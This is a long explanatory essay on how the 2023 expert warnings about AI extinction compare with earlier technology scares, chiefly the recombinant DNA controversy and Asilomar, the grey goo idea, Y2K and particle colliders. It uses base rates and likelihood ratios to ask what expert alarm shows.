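# Past Waves of Expert Alarm about Technology and What They Say about the 2023 AI Warnings

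## The 2023 warnings about AI and the past scares they are compared with

Between March and November 2023, many leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of several companies that build it publicly warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction. This episode, the 2023 surge, was an alarm wave, a short period in which many experts publicly warn of grave harm from one technology and the press covers their warnings. Commentators soon began to cite earlier alarm waves, some to calm the public and some to rouse it.

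Most people cannot judge the technical case for or against an AI catastrophe, so they rely largely on the fact that experts are worried. The comparison is appealing because the record of earlier expert warnings looks like a way to decide how much weight to give that worry.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The surge of warnings began just after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control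 over civilisation, though the word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field, and the other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in March, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio. The count later passed 31,000. There is reason for some caution about these figures, since the letter leaked early and somebody added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

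On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks, the mathematical models on which systems like GPT-4 are based. He had not signed the March letter. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) describes his regret over his life's work and his fear of what "bad actors" would do with it. Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 or less. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and denied that he had resigned in protest against the company, as some readers had thought.

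The third event came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The coalition differed from the one in March, when leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to back the pause, as the Associated Press noted in *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, carried by KSL.

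Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Associated Press that he had kept the centre's *Statement on AI Risk* short so that people who disagreed about the most likely risks and the best remedies could all sign it. Its preamble gives a further aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Because the statement is a single sentence, a signature shows that the signatory was worried, but almost nothing about why or how much. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee.

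Press coverage continued into the summer. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile chronicle of what its author calls the AI panic, identifies *TIME* magazine's cover of 12 June, "The End of Humanity", as the peak of a "headline competition". In November the British government hosted experts and world leaders at an AI Safety Summit.

### Precedents on both sides

The best-known appeal to history came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, in a long essay published on 6 June on his firm's site, a16z. He argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and that AI was now doing the same. Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI is central to many of the start-ups in which Andreessen invests. But Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, also found the argument "sound". Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, could not see how AI might cause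 extinction, and cited a website that collects old fears, such as the fear that elevators cause brain fever. He added, however, that the current wave was more intense than earlier ones and had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

Others cited lists of failed predictions. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) began with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. He then listed forecasts of mass famine in the 1970s, the loss of three quarters of animal species by 2000, and collapse after a peak in oil production. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave a similar list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* and called AI the latest in a series of panics "all of which have proven to be wrong". He included a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would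 quickly kill tens of millions. A pandemic did come, but Lewis counts the prediction as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years.

The people sounding the alarm also cited precedents. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute gave human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes as cases in which society had "hit pause", and in its FAQs it pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute adopted problematic aspects of Asilomar, which was expert-driven and invitation-only. Hendrycks cited the physicists who discussed the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Bill McKibben, an early writer on global warming who signed the May statement, told the Associated Press that the world had ignored the first climate warnings and would be wise to think this time. In *Big Bang,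 Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) recalled the engineers who argued for hours against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in January 1986. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died.

Some writers compared the 2023 warnings with a past scare more to learn from it than to win an argument. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023), who had covered Asilomar as a journalist, compared the pause letter with the 1974 letter in which biologists asked for a halt to certain experiments. He wrote that in both cases a fairly specific worry among researchers soon became a proxy for all kinds of political and even spiritual unease. He also saw a large difference: private companies do much of the AI research and are harder to regulate than universities. Rogers drew some comfort from the comparison, because genetics had turned out to be far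 more complicated than anyone expected and AI might too. That comfort also depends on his premise that an AI would need to be conscious to cause extinction. But David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped promote the May statement, told the Associated Press that systems need not be self-aware to be a threat.

The widest search was *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, published in December 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The group found five cases, including Manhattan Project physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and astronomers who argued over sending messages to possible aliens. The physicists could calculate an answer, but the group noted that AI researchers have no agreed method for doing so.

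The millennium bug has been used both to support and to dismiss warnings about AI. In late 2023, the newspaper columnist Peggy Noonan urged readers to treat AI as "Y2K, only real" (*AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*). The comparison is still in use, but Loeb, a historian who has studied the bug, warns in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that it cannot show whether AI will end the world.

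### Was the harm real, and were the warnings evidence?

Nuclear war appears in three of these arguments and plays a different role in each. Bailey counts Russell's forecast among the failed prophecies. Lewis makes nuclear war the one exception on his list, the only real threat of this size that any technology has ever posed. Hendrycks treats the nuclear scientists as the model to imitate. All three can be right about the facts, because the comparisons mix two questions. One is whether the feared harm was real. The other is whether the warnings were evidence about that harm, so that someone who knew only that the experts were alarmed should have become more worried.

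An earthquake scare in the American Midwest shows how much the answers can differ. Iben Browning, a self-styled climatologist, predicted a major earthquake near the small town of New Madrid, Missouri, for 3 December 1990, but none occurred that day. An advertisement reproduced in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) put the chance at 50-50. A national panel of earthquake experts reviewed the prediction and found no scientific basis for it, but according to LibreTexts' *A Mix of Science and Astrology*, their rejection only made the story bigger. Schools closed in four states, and so many reporters came to New Madrid that they interviewed each other, according to Indiana University's *How the media covered the "earthquake"*.

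Yet the danger was real. *Districts Take Precautions for Predicted Midwest Temblor* (Flax, 1990) noted that the town lies on a historically active fault and that a smaller earthquake had done minor damage in the area only the week before. Browning's forecast and the headlines would have been the same whether or not the fault was about to slip, so they weren't evidence either way. It would also have been a mistake to conclude on 4 December, after the predicted day had passed quietly, that the fault was harmless. Browning was one man whom the experts opposed, so his case is a poor comparison for 2023, but many experts who merely repeat one another could be just as uninformative.

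### False alarms, base rates and likelihood ratios

A feared harm may fail to arrive because the warning was a false alarm, and the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted. It may also fail to arrive because people acted on the warning and averted it. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the precautions, which a list of catastrophes that never came does not provide. Rogers writes that the Asilomar rules have "worked well enough" and that fifty years have passed without a genetic engineering disaster, but there would also have been no disaster if the experiments had been safe all along. Noonan is careful on this point, saying that remedies for the millennium bug "may have saved the day".

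Such lists supply a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared to judge its likely outcome. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that turned out a given way. If 2 alarms in a class of 40 proved justified, the base rate is 5 per cent. The rate therefore depends on which cases are included. Lewis includes famine forecasts and peak oil, and gets a rate near zero. Price picks only disasters, *Challenger* and ships whose crews ignored iceberg warnings, and would get a rate near 100 per cent.

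The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a claim. It is the number of times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use it, one multiplies the odds one held before by the ratio:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that one major new technology in twenty carries a catastrophic danger, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that experts are four times as likely to raise a wave of alarm over a dangerous technology as over a safe one. Once the alarm has sounded, the odds are 4 to 19, and the probability has gone from 5 per cent to about 17. Had the experts been equally likely to sound the alarm in either case, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would still be 5 per cent. (The starting figure here covers all major technologies. A base rate that comes from past alarms,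 like the 2 in 40 above, already has the alarm built in, and multiplying it by the ratio would count the same warnings twice.)

In these terms, the 2023 commentators disagreed about the likelihood ratio. If Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, then a panic is equally probable whether or not the technology is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the panic is not evidence of either danger or safety. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that a moral panic does not show there is nothing to worry about. He bases his case for safety on a separate argument, that AI is computer code with no goals of its own. Ng's remark about prominent scientists suggests a higher ratio for expert alarm. The fears about elevators and brain fever came from the general public. If specialists are less easily alarmed by a harmless technology, their alarm has a ratio above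 1, provided that they based it on the technology itself rather than on each other's alarm.

Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is so much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that could end the species. By that standard, even a base rate of 5 per cent, which a sceptic might quote as reassurance, would be intolerable. Andreessen replies to such arguments that "You can't prove it won't happen!" is not a testable hypothesis. He has a point, because high stakes alone do not show how probable a catastrophe is. Past scares are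 one of the few sources of evidence for estimating that probability.

### Four scares with an independent check

Four of the precedents are more useful than the rest because, in each case, people could eventually judge the danger by evidence other than the number of worried experts.

- **Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that joined genetic material from different organisms, for fear of creating deadly new germs, and laboratory tests later measured the danger.
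- **Grey goo.** In a 1986 book that the University of Toronto Magazine summarises, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic self-copying machines that devour every living thing, and the dispute turned on arguments about whether anyone could build them.
- **The Y2K bug.** Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have failed on 1 January 2000, and a comparison of countries that spent much and little on repairs gives some idea of what would have happened without them.
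- **Particle colliders.** In 1999, before a new collider started up near New York, and again in 2008 with the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, some people feared that the machines would create a black hole or another object able to destroy the Earth, and physicists answered with theory and with observations of the natural collisions that cosmic rays have been causing for billions of years.

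## Recombinant DNA and the laboratory tests of its danger

To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut the DNA of different organisms with an enzyme that recognises one short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut by the same enzyme can then join. If one piece is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome, the bacterium copies the foreign piece along with it. A flask of bacteria then yields billions of copies of a single gene. In the early 1970s researchers usually used *Escherichia coli*, which biologists had studied for decades and which lives in the human gut.

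### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

The alarm started with an experiment that nobody completed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to see whether SV40's DNA would multiply inside bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and human cells infected with it in a dish come to look like tumour cells. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine, but the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. This history comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a memoir by the man who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, when it wrote its rules for recombinant DNA research.

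In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human intestines, and Pollack worried that a bacterium carrying DNA from a tumour virus could escape from the flask, infect someone and spread the viral genes from person to person. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the bacterial part of the work.

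Accounts differ on whether Berg planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he never planned to do so deliberately, whereas Fredrickson describes it as a definite step that Berg postponed. Berg's group did make the hybrid DNA in 1972 and kept it out of *E. coli*. It would probably have done little there. *SV40 Dimerization*, a Harvard teaching page, explains that the way the group assembled the molecule would have prevented it from copying itself in the bacterium. Pollack could not have known that when he telephoned, because the molecule did not yet exist.

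Berg then arranged a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists who attended, about 100 in all, reviewed the evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people and found no proven case. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had refused to share some of his own hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. He said afterwards that the meeting had left him less worried about laboratory viruses, and the alarm might have ended there if the technique had not advanced.

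### The letters and the halt

Berg's method was slow and needed several enzymes. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to do the same with one enzyme, and used it to join two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Boyer described the result in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the dangers. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences.

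In their draft of that letter, Singer and Soll (1973) stated that certain hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous". One colleague objected that this was too strong, since nobody could know whether they were hazardous. The published letter said only that some might prove hazardous. Both versions asked for a committee to study the problem.

The Academy gave the task to Berg. By then researchers were asking him for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that they were planning the same sort of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. He told the magazine he was "really shocked". In April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they decided to ask for a halt.

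Their appeal appeared in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

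For a third type, joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They also wanted the NIH to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, acknowledged that their concern was one of "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

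The moratorium was voluntary and lasted about seven months, from July 1974 to the end of February 1975. No one had asked a whole field of science to do such a thing before. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Grace (2015) reached this conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of what people worried about AI could learn from the biologists, and the National Library of Medicine agrees. Grace lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seem to have mattered. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the signatories, set aside work on polio. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum around the world, pledging to stop experiments he was already running and arguing for even tighter limits.

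Not everyone who complied with the appeal agreed with it. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read it in *Nature*, where a missing word made it seem to forbid research he had been doing for years, and he wrote to the journal that he wished the authors had been less pompous.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists, around 90 of them American, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the halt. They had to rank the dangers of experiments that nobody had done. Watson, who already regretted signing the letter, complained that they could not even measure the risks.

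Laboratories mostly used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, presented experiments in which K-12 showed little tendency to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. When a panel proposed an elaborate scheme of restrictions, Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They conceded, rather sheepishly, that they probably had too little.

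The exchange exposed a weakness in the alarm. The people raising it were leading experts on DNA, but they feared an infectious disease, and few of them had studied how such diseases take hold and spread. Their eminence was therefore weaker evidence of a coming epidemic than it seemed. Not all the specialists in disease were calm, however. Stanley Falkow, who had medical training and an encyclopaedic knowledge of bacteria, was among those at the meeting who favoured caution.

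Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge, promoted the most useful new idea, which he called biological containment. Besides keeping the bacteria behind filters and airlocks, researchers could cripple them genetically so that they died outside the laboratory. On the third evening a group of lawyers described what might happen in court if somebody fell ill. The organisers were determined not to leave without a statement, and then stayed up most of the night writing one. Near noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands on the statement, and four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

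The final version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that most work resume, with precautions in proportion to the estimated risk. At the lowest of four levels, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks and shower before leaving. The moratorium ended only in part, because three kinds of experiment remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any recombinant organism able to make a harmful product.

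Berg and colleagues also acknowledged in the statement that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They asked for experiments on both questions and said that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they suspected.

Grace notes that the organisers explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings from the agenda, although unease about both may have added to the general concern. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists were not fit to regulate the field alone, and asked for the moratorium to be extended until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

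### Guidelines, hearings and bills

Sixteen journalists attended the conference on condition that they file nothing until it ended. Their reports were mostly respectful. The day after the vote, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines.

The rules had separate scales for physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the regime for the most dangerous known germs. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard K-12 strain, to EK3. At the middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required them to feed the strain to animals to confirm that it was safe. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion bacteria, so a spill would still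 leave some 10,000 alive. For that reason, the rules relied on several barriers together.

The guidelines applied to the NIH's own laboratories and to anyone working on its grants or contracts. The agency announced that it expected others to follow them too (NIH, 1976), but it could not force them to. Many private companies later submitted their work for review voluntarily.

The public argument began in earnest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on the day the guidelines came out. Harvard had asked to build a containment laboratory there, and Mayor Al Vellucci, who liked fighting with the university, asked whether its scientists might produce an incurable disease or a monster. The first hearing filled City Hall and lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

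The board took its work seriously despite the theatrics at the first hearing. Its members visited laboratories, staged a debate between two Nobel laureates and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. They then recommended rules close to the NIH's, and Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton also debated restrictions.

Congress posed a greater threat to the scientists. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills, and none became law.

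By this stage people were arguing about more than germs. On television in March 1977, Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, told Berg that the real issue was whether anyone should be doing such work at all. Experiments on mice could not settle that question. Berg, who spent much of those years travelling to council meetings and hearings, described the exercise to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous".

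### Could the bacteria survive, and could they infect?

The biological question was narrower, and researchers could break it into steps, all of which had to happen for Pollack's accident to occur. The altered bacterium had to get out of the laboratory and into a person. It then had to survive in the gut, or pass its new DNA to a bacterium that could. Finally, the foreign DNA had to do harm there.

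One group of experiments tested survival. Curtiss, who wrote the 16-page memorandum, had developed a crippled version of K-12 called χ1776. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin tried to establish it in rats and mice raised without any bacteria. Such animals have underdeveloped immune systems and no resident microbes to compete with the strain, so they ought to be the easiest hosts to colonize. Every attempt failed, and for up to two months after giving the animals the strain, the researchers could not grow live bacteria from their droppings or tissues.

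The microbiologist Stuart Levy found that disabled strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than anyone had predicted. Other NIH-funded studies found *E. coli* lasting longer than expected in sewage plants, in the air and on bench tops. None of these studies showed colonisation, but a bacterium that only passes through the gut may still have time to transfer a plasmid. Opponents of looser rules also pointed out that the transfer experiments had left out anaerobes, the bacteria that live without oxygen and make up most of the human gut's population.

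In June 1977 the NIH gathered specialists in infectious disease in Falmouth, Massachusetts, for the discussion that Anderson had found missing at Asilomar. They considered what a harmless bacterium would need to do to cause an epidemic. It must survive the stomach, attach to the gut, compete with the bacteria already there, resist the body's defences and spread to new hosts. Each of these abilities depends on genes that K-12 lacks or has lost, and adding one fragment of foreign DNA would not supply them all. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* had made a similar argument that February, noting that only a minute fraction of bacterial species can cause disease.

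The Falmouth participants agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ in this way, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* devoted an issue to the workshop, titled *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*. Fredrickson dates the dismissal of that danger to this meeting. The case was strong and drew on decades of research on gut infections, but it rested mainly on argument. It also addressed only the risk of a K-12 epidemic. A laboratory worker might still fall ill, or a plasmid might move into a hardier strain.

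The NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the most direct test, and published the results in *Science* in 1979 with Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and others. They set out to build something like the organism that Pollack had feared, using polyoma, a related virus that causes tumours in rodents, instead of SV40. Mice offered a sensitive test for infection because a very small amount of polyoma can infect them, and they then make antibodies that a blood test can detect. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the team put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection.

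The mice did not become infected. Viral DNA that could start an infection on its own seemed harmless inside a bacterium. The one exception came in related experiments, where the team carried the polyoma DNA in a virus that infects bacteria. Some of these hybrids did infect mice when the researchers purified and injected them, although much less efficiently than polyoma itself.

Most of the field took this as good news. If a virus is far less infectious inside *E. coli* than on its own, then cloning it is safer than the ordinary virus research that biologists had been doing for years on open benches. But Rosenberg and Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the polyoma results supported the opposite conclusion, and a member of the NIH's own advisory committee agreed with them. They had a point about the exception, since it proved that viral DNA could go through bacteria and come out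 able to infect an animal. However, that infection required injecting a purified preparation, which is very different from a spill on a bench.

### How much the tests could exclude

An experiment in which nothing happens gives a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability of harm. With invented numbers, suppose that 100 mice receive a dose and none falls ill. If each had a probability *p* of infection, the chance of seeing no infections at all would be

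(1 − *p*)^100

which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. The experimenter can therefore rule out anything much above 3 per cent with the customary 95 per cent confidence, but cannot rule out 1 per cent. Taken alone, that would be poor comfort for a technique that thousands of laboratories might use every day.

Researchers made their test conditions much worse than any likely accident so that they could learn more from the results. If a mouse stayed well after an injection of bacteria, that was some evidence about the risk to a technician who swallowed a trace. Researchers could also multiply the probabilities of the separate steps. If escape, survival and infection are each improbable, the probability of all three together is much smaller. But this calculation depends on a complete list of steps and assumes that there is no shortcut between them. The dispute over the bacterial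 virus was about such a shortcut.

The evidence nearly ruled out an epidemic caused by K-12 carrying a stray piece of DNA. It covered other viruses and other bacteria less well, and it had little bearing on toxin genes or deliberate misuse. These were mostly the areas where the Asilomar organisers had asked for the greatest care.

### The retreat from regulation

In February 1978 Berg drafted a follow-up to his 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had by then used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm, and that the intervening years had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published the draft. Kennedy had given up on his own bill after strong opposition from scientists, and pressure for legislation was fading anyway.

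The Asilomar restrictions stayed largely in force until revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. These greatly eased the rules for K-12 because, according to a library note on an excerpt from Fredrickson's diary, there was a growing realisation that the work did not pose the dangers scientists had feared. In September the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 experiments, although some members protested that the risk studies were unfinished. By January 1980 nearly all experiments were at the lowest level of concern.

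The guidelines became voluntary in 1981, according to Distillations. A decade later, Fredrickson described them as still governing both public and private work in the United States, so Distillations overstates their decline in saying that they all but disappeared after 1981. By 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on anyone.

Watson thought the moratorium had been a silly emotional response and that scientists should be ashamed of it. Berg came to believe that he and his colleagues had overestimated the danger, but that caution had been reasonable when nobody had any data. Asked on television in 1977 whether he would do the same again, he said it had been right "in that time and place" and declined to go further. Baltimore said decades later that things would have been much worse without Asilomar.

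Susan Wright of the University of Michigan doubted that evidence was the main reason for the retreat. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traced the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, and her book *Molecular Politics* drew on interviews and dozens of archives. She argued that much uncertainty remained throughout, so the science alone could not settle policy, and the interests of elite researchers, and then of a new industry, shaped it instead. She thought that Asilomar had prepared the way for this by treating the issue as a technical one for biologists to manage. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* had made a cruder version of the point during the controversy, arguing that scientists with careers to make from the technique might judge its risks differently from most working people.

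The dates partly support Wright. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in 1976, and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in October 1980. The polyoma papers appeared after the looser guidelines had come into force, so their publication cannot have prompted the change. Her comparison with Britain is stronger evidence. The British committee that oversaw the research included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from the American one, although scientists in both countries could read the same studies. After 1978, worries about foreign competition overcame the unions' reservations, and British policy moved back towards the American one.

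Even so, a self-interested argument can be correct. Wright's case shows that regulators may have relaxed the rules faster than the evidence then justified, but not that the danger was real. Better evidence about the danger came from what happened after the rules were relaxed. A clean safety record under strict containment could have meant either that the alarm was false or that the precautions had prevented harm. Once most of the work had moved to ordinary lab benches, the precautions could no longer explain much of the record, and there was still no epidemic.

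The warning looks like a false alarm for K-12 and ordinary experiments. It is harder to say for the experiments that Asilomar put off limits, because people either avoided them or did them under precautions, and that caution may have prevented some harm. The precautions were also useful whether or not the original fear was justified. Biochemists who had been pipetting virus cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection, learned to handle germs properly. Berg later counted better laboratory safety among the most important results of the conference.

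### Fifty years on, and mirror bacteria

In February 2025, scientists, ethicists and others returned to Asilomar for an anniversary summit. One of its organisers, the historian Luis Campos, told Distillations that he hoped to recover the feeling of a time when the science was unsettled and well-trained people were still changing their minds.

They had a new case to consider, a warning against creating mirror bacteria that 38 scientists had published in *Science* two months earlier, in December 2024. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect this one. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and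 plants and spread with little to stop it. They thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the project.

Researchers met again in 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and discussed which related work could safely continue. Mirror-image molecules on their own cannot reproduce, and chemists already study them as possible drugs.

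In 1974, biologists asked for a pause in work that was already under way, and within five years they had tested the danger by putting a version of the feared organism into mice. Such a test is much less attractive for mirror bacteria, because a full trial would require somebody to make one. Researchers can still test how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules.

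## Grey goo and the argument over whether it could be built

The people who worried about grey goo feared self-copying machines that nobody has ever made. They had nothing to test, unlike the biologists of the 1970s, who could test their fear because they had the bacteria, the virus and the mice. Scientists and engineers argued over whether anyone could build the machines, and the alarm faded before they had settled the question.

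### Drexler's replicator

The grey goo scenario comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986) by Eric Drexler, who was then attached to MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. The physicist Freeman Dyson had already raised the same worry in a 1972 lecture, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of designs for machines that build copies of themselves.

Drexler's basic device was the assembler, a machine much smaller than a cell. Its stubby arm, about a hundred atoms long, would put molecules in place one at a time, following instructions on a tape. If the tape described the assembler, the tape reader, a simple computer and the other parts, the system could build a copy of itself, which would make it a replicator.

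Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage in which Drexler worked out how fast this would go. He put the parts at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms a second, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to the time a bacterium needs in good conditions. Each copy then starts building too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds:

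number after *t* seconds = 2^(*t*/1,000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 doublings at 1,000 seconds each, which would turn one replicator into about 68.7 billion. Drexler added, correctly, that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kg, so reaching a tonne would take about 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours. After 106 doublings, at about 29 and a half hours, the machines would contain as much carbon as all living things on Earth combined.

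Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals, with the number of copies doubling every 1,000 seconds. Outside the bottle, the replicators could keep doubling at that rate only if every copy had a source of energy and the right chemical elements within reach, in roughly the proportions its design required. Each copy would also have to shed its waste heat without overheating itself or its raw material, and the copies would have to spread out fast enough to keep reaching fresh supplies.

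In his chapter on dangers, Drexler supposed that tough, omnivorous replicators, a kind of artificial "bacteria", might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could be enough to start this. The replicators need not be grey or gooey. He explained that the name "grey goo" was meant to suggest that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

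### From a book to the front pages

The idea reached a much wider public in the spring of 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Markoff (2000), reporting on the 20,000-word essay, called Joy an "unlikely prophet" because people in the computer industry were usually optimists. Joy was worried about genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology. He feared that the products of all three, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, might copy themselves, so that one accidental or deliberate release could do harm far out of proportion to the original act.

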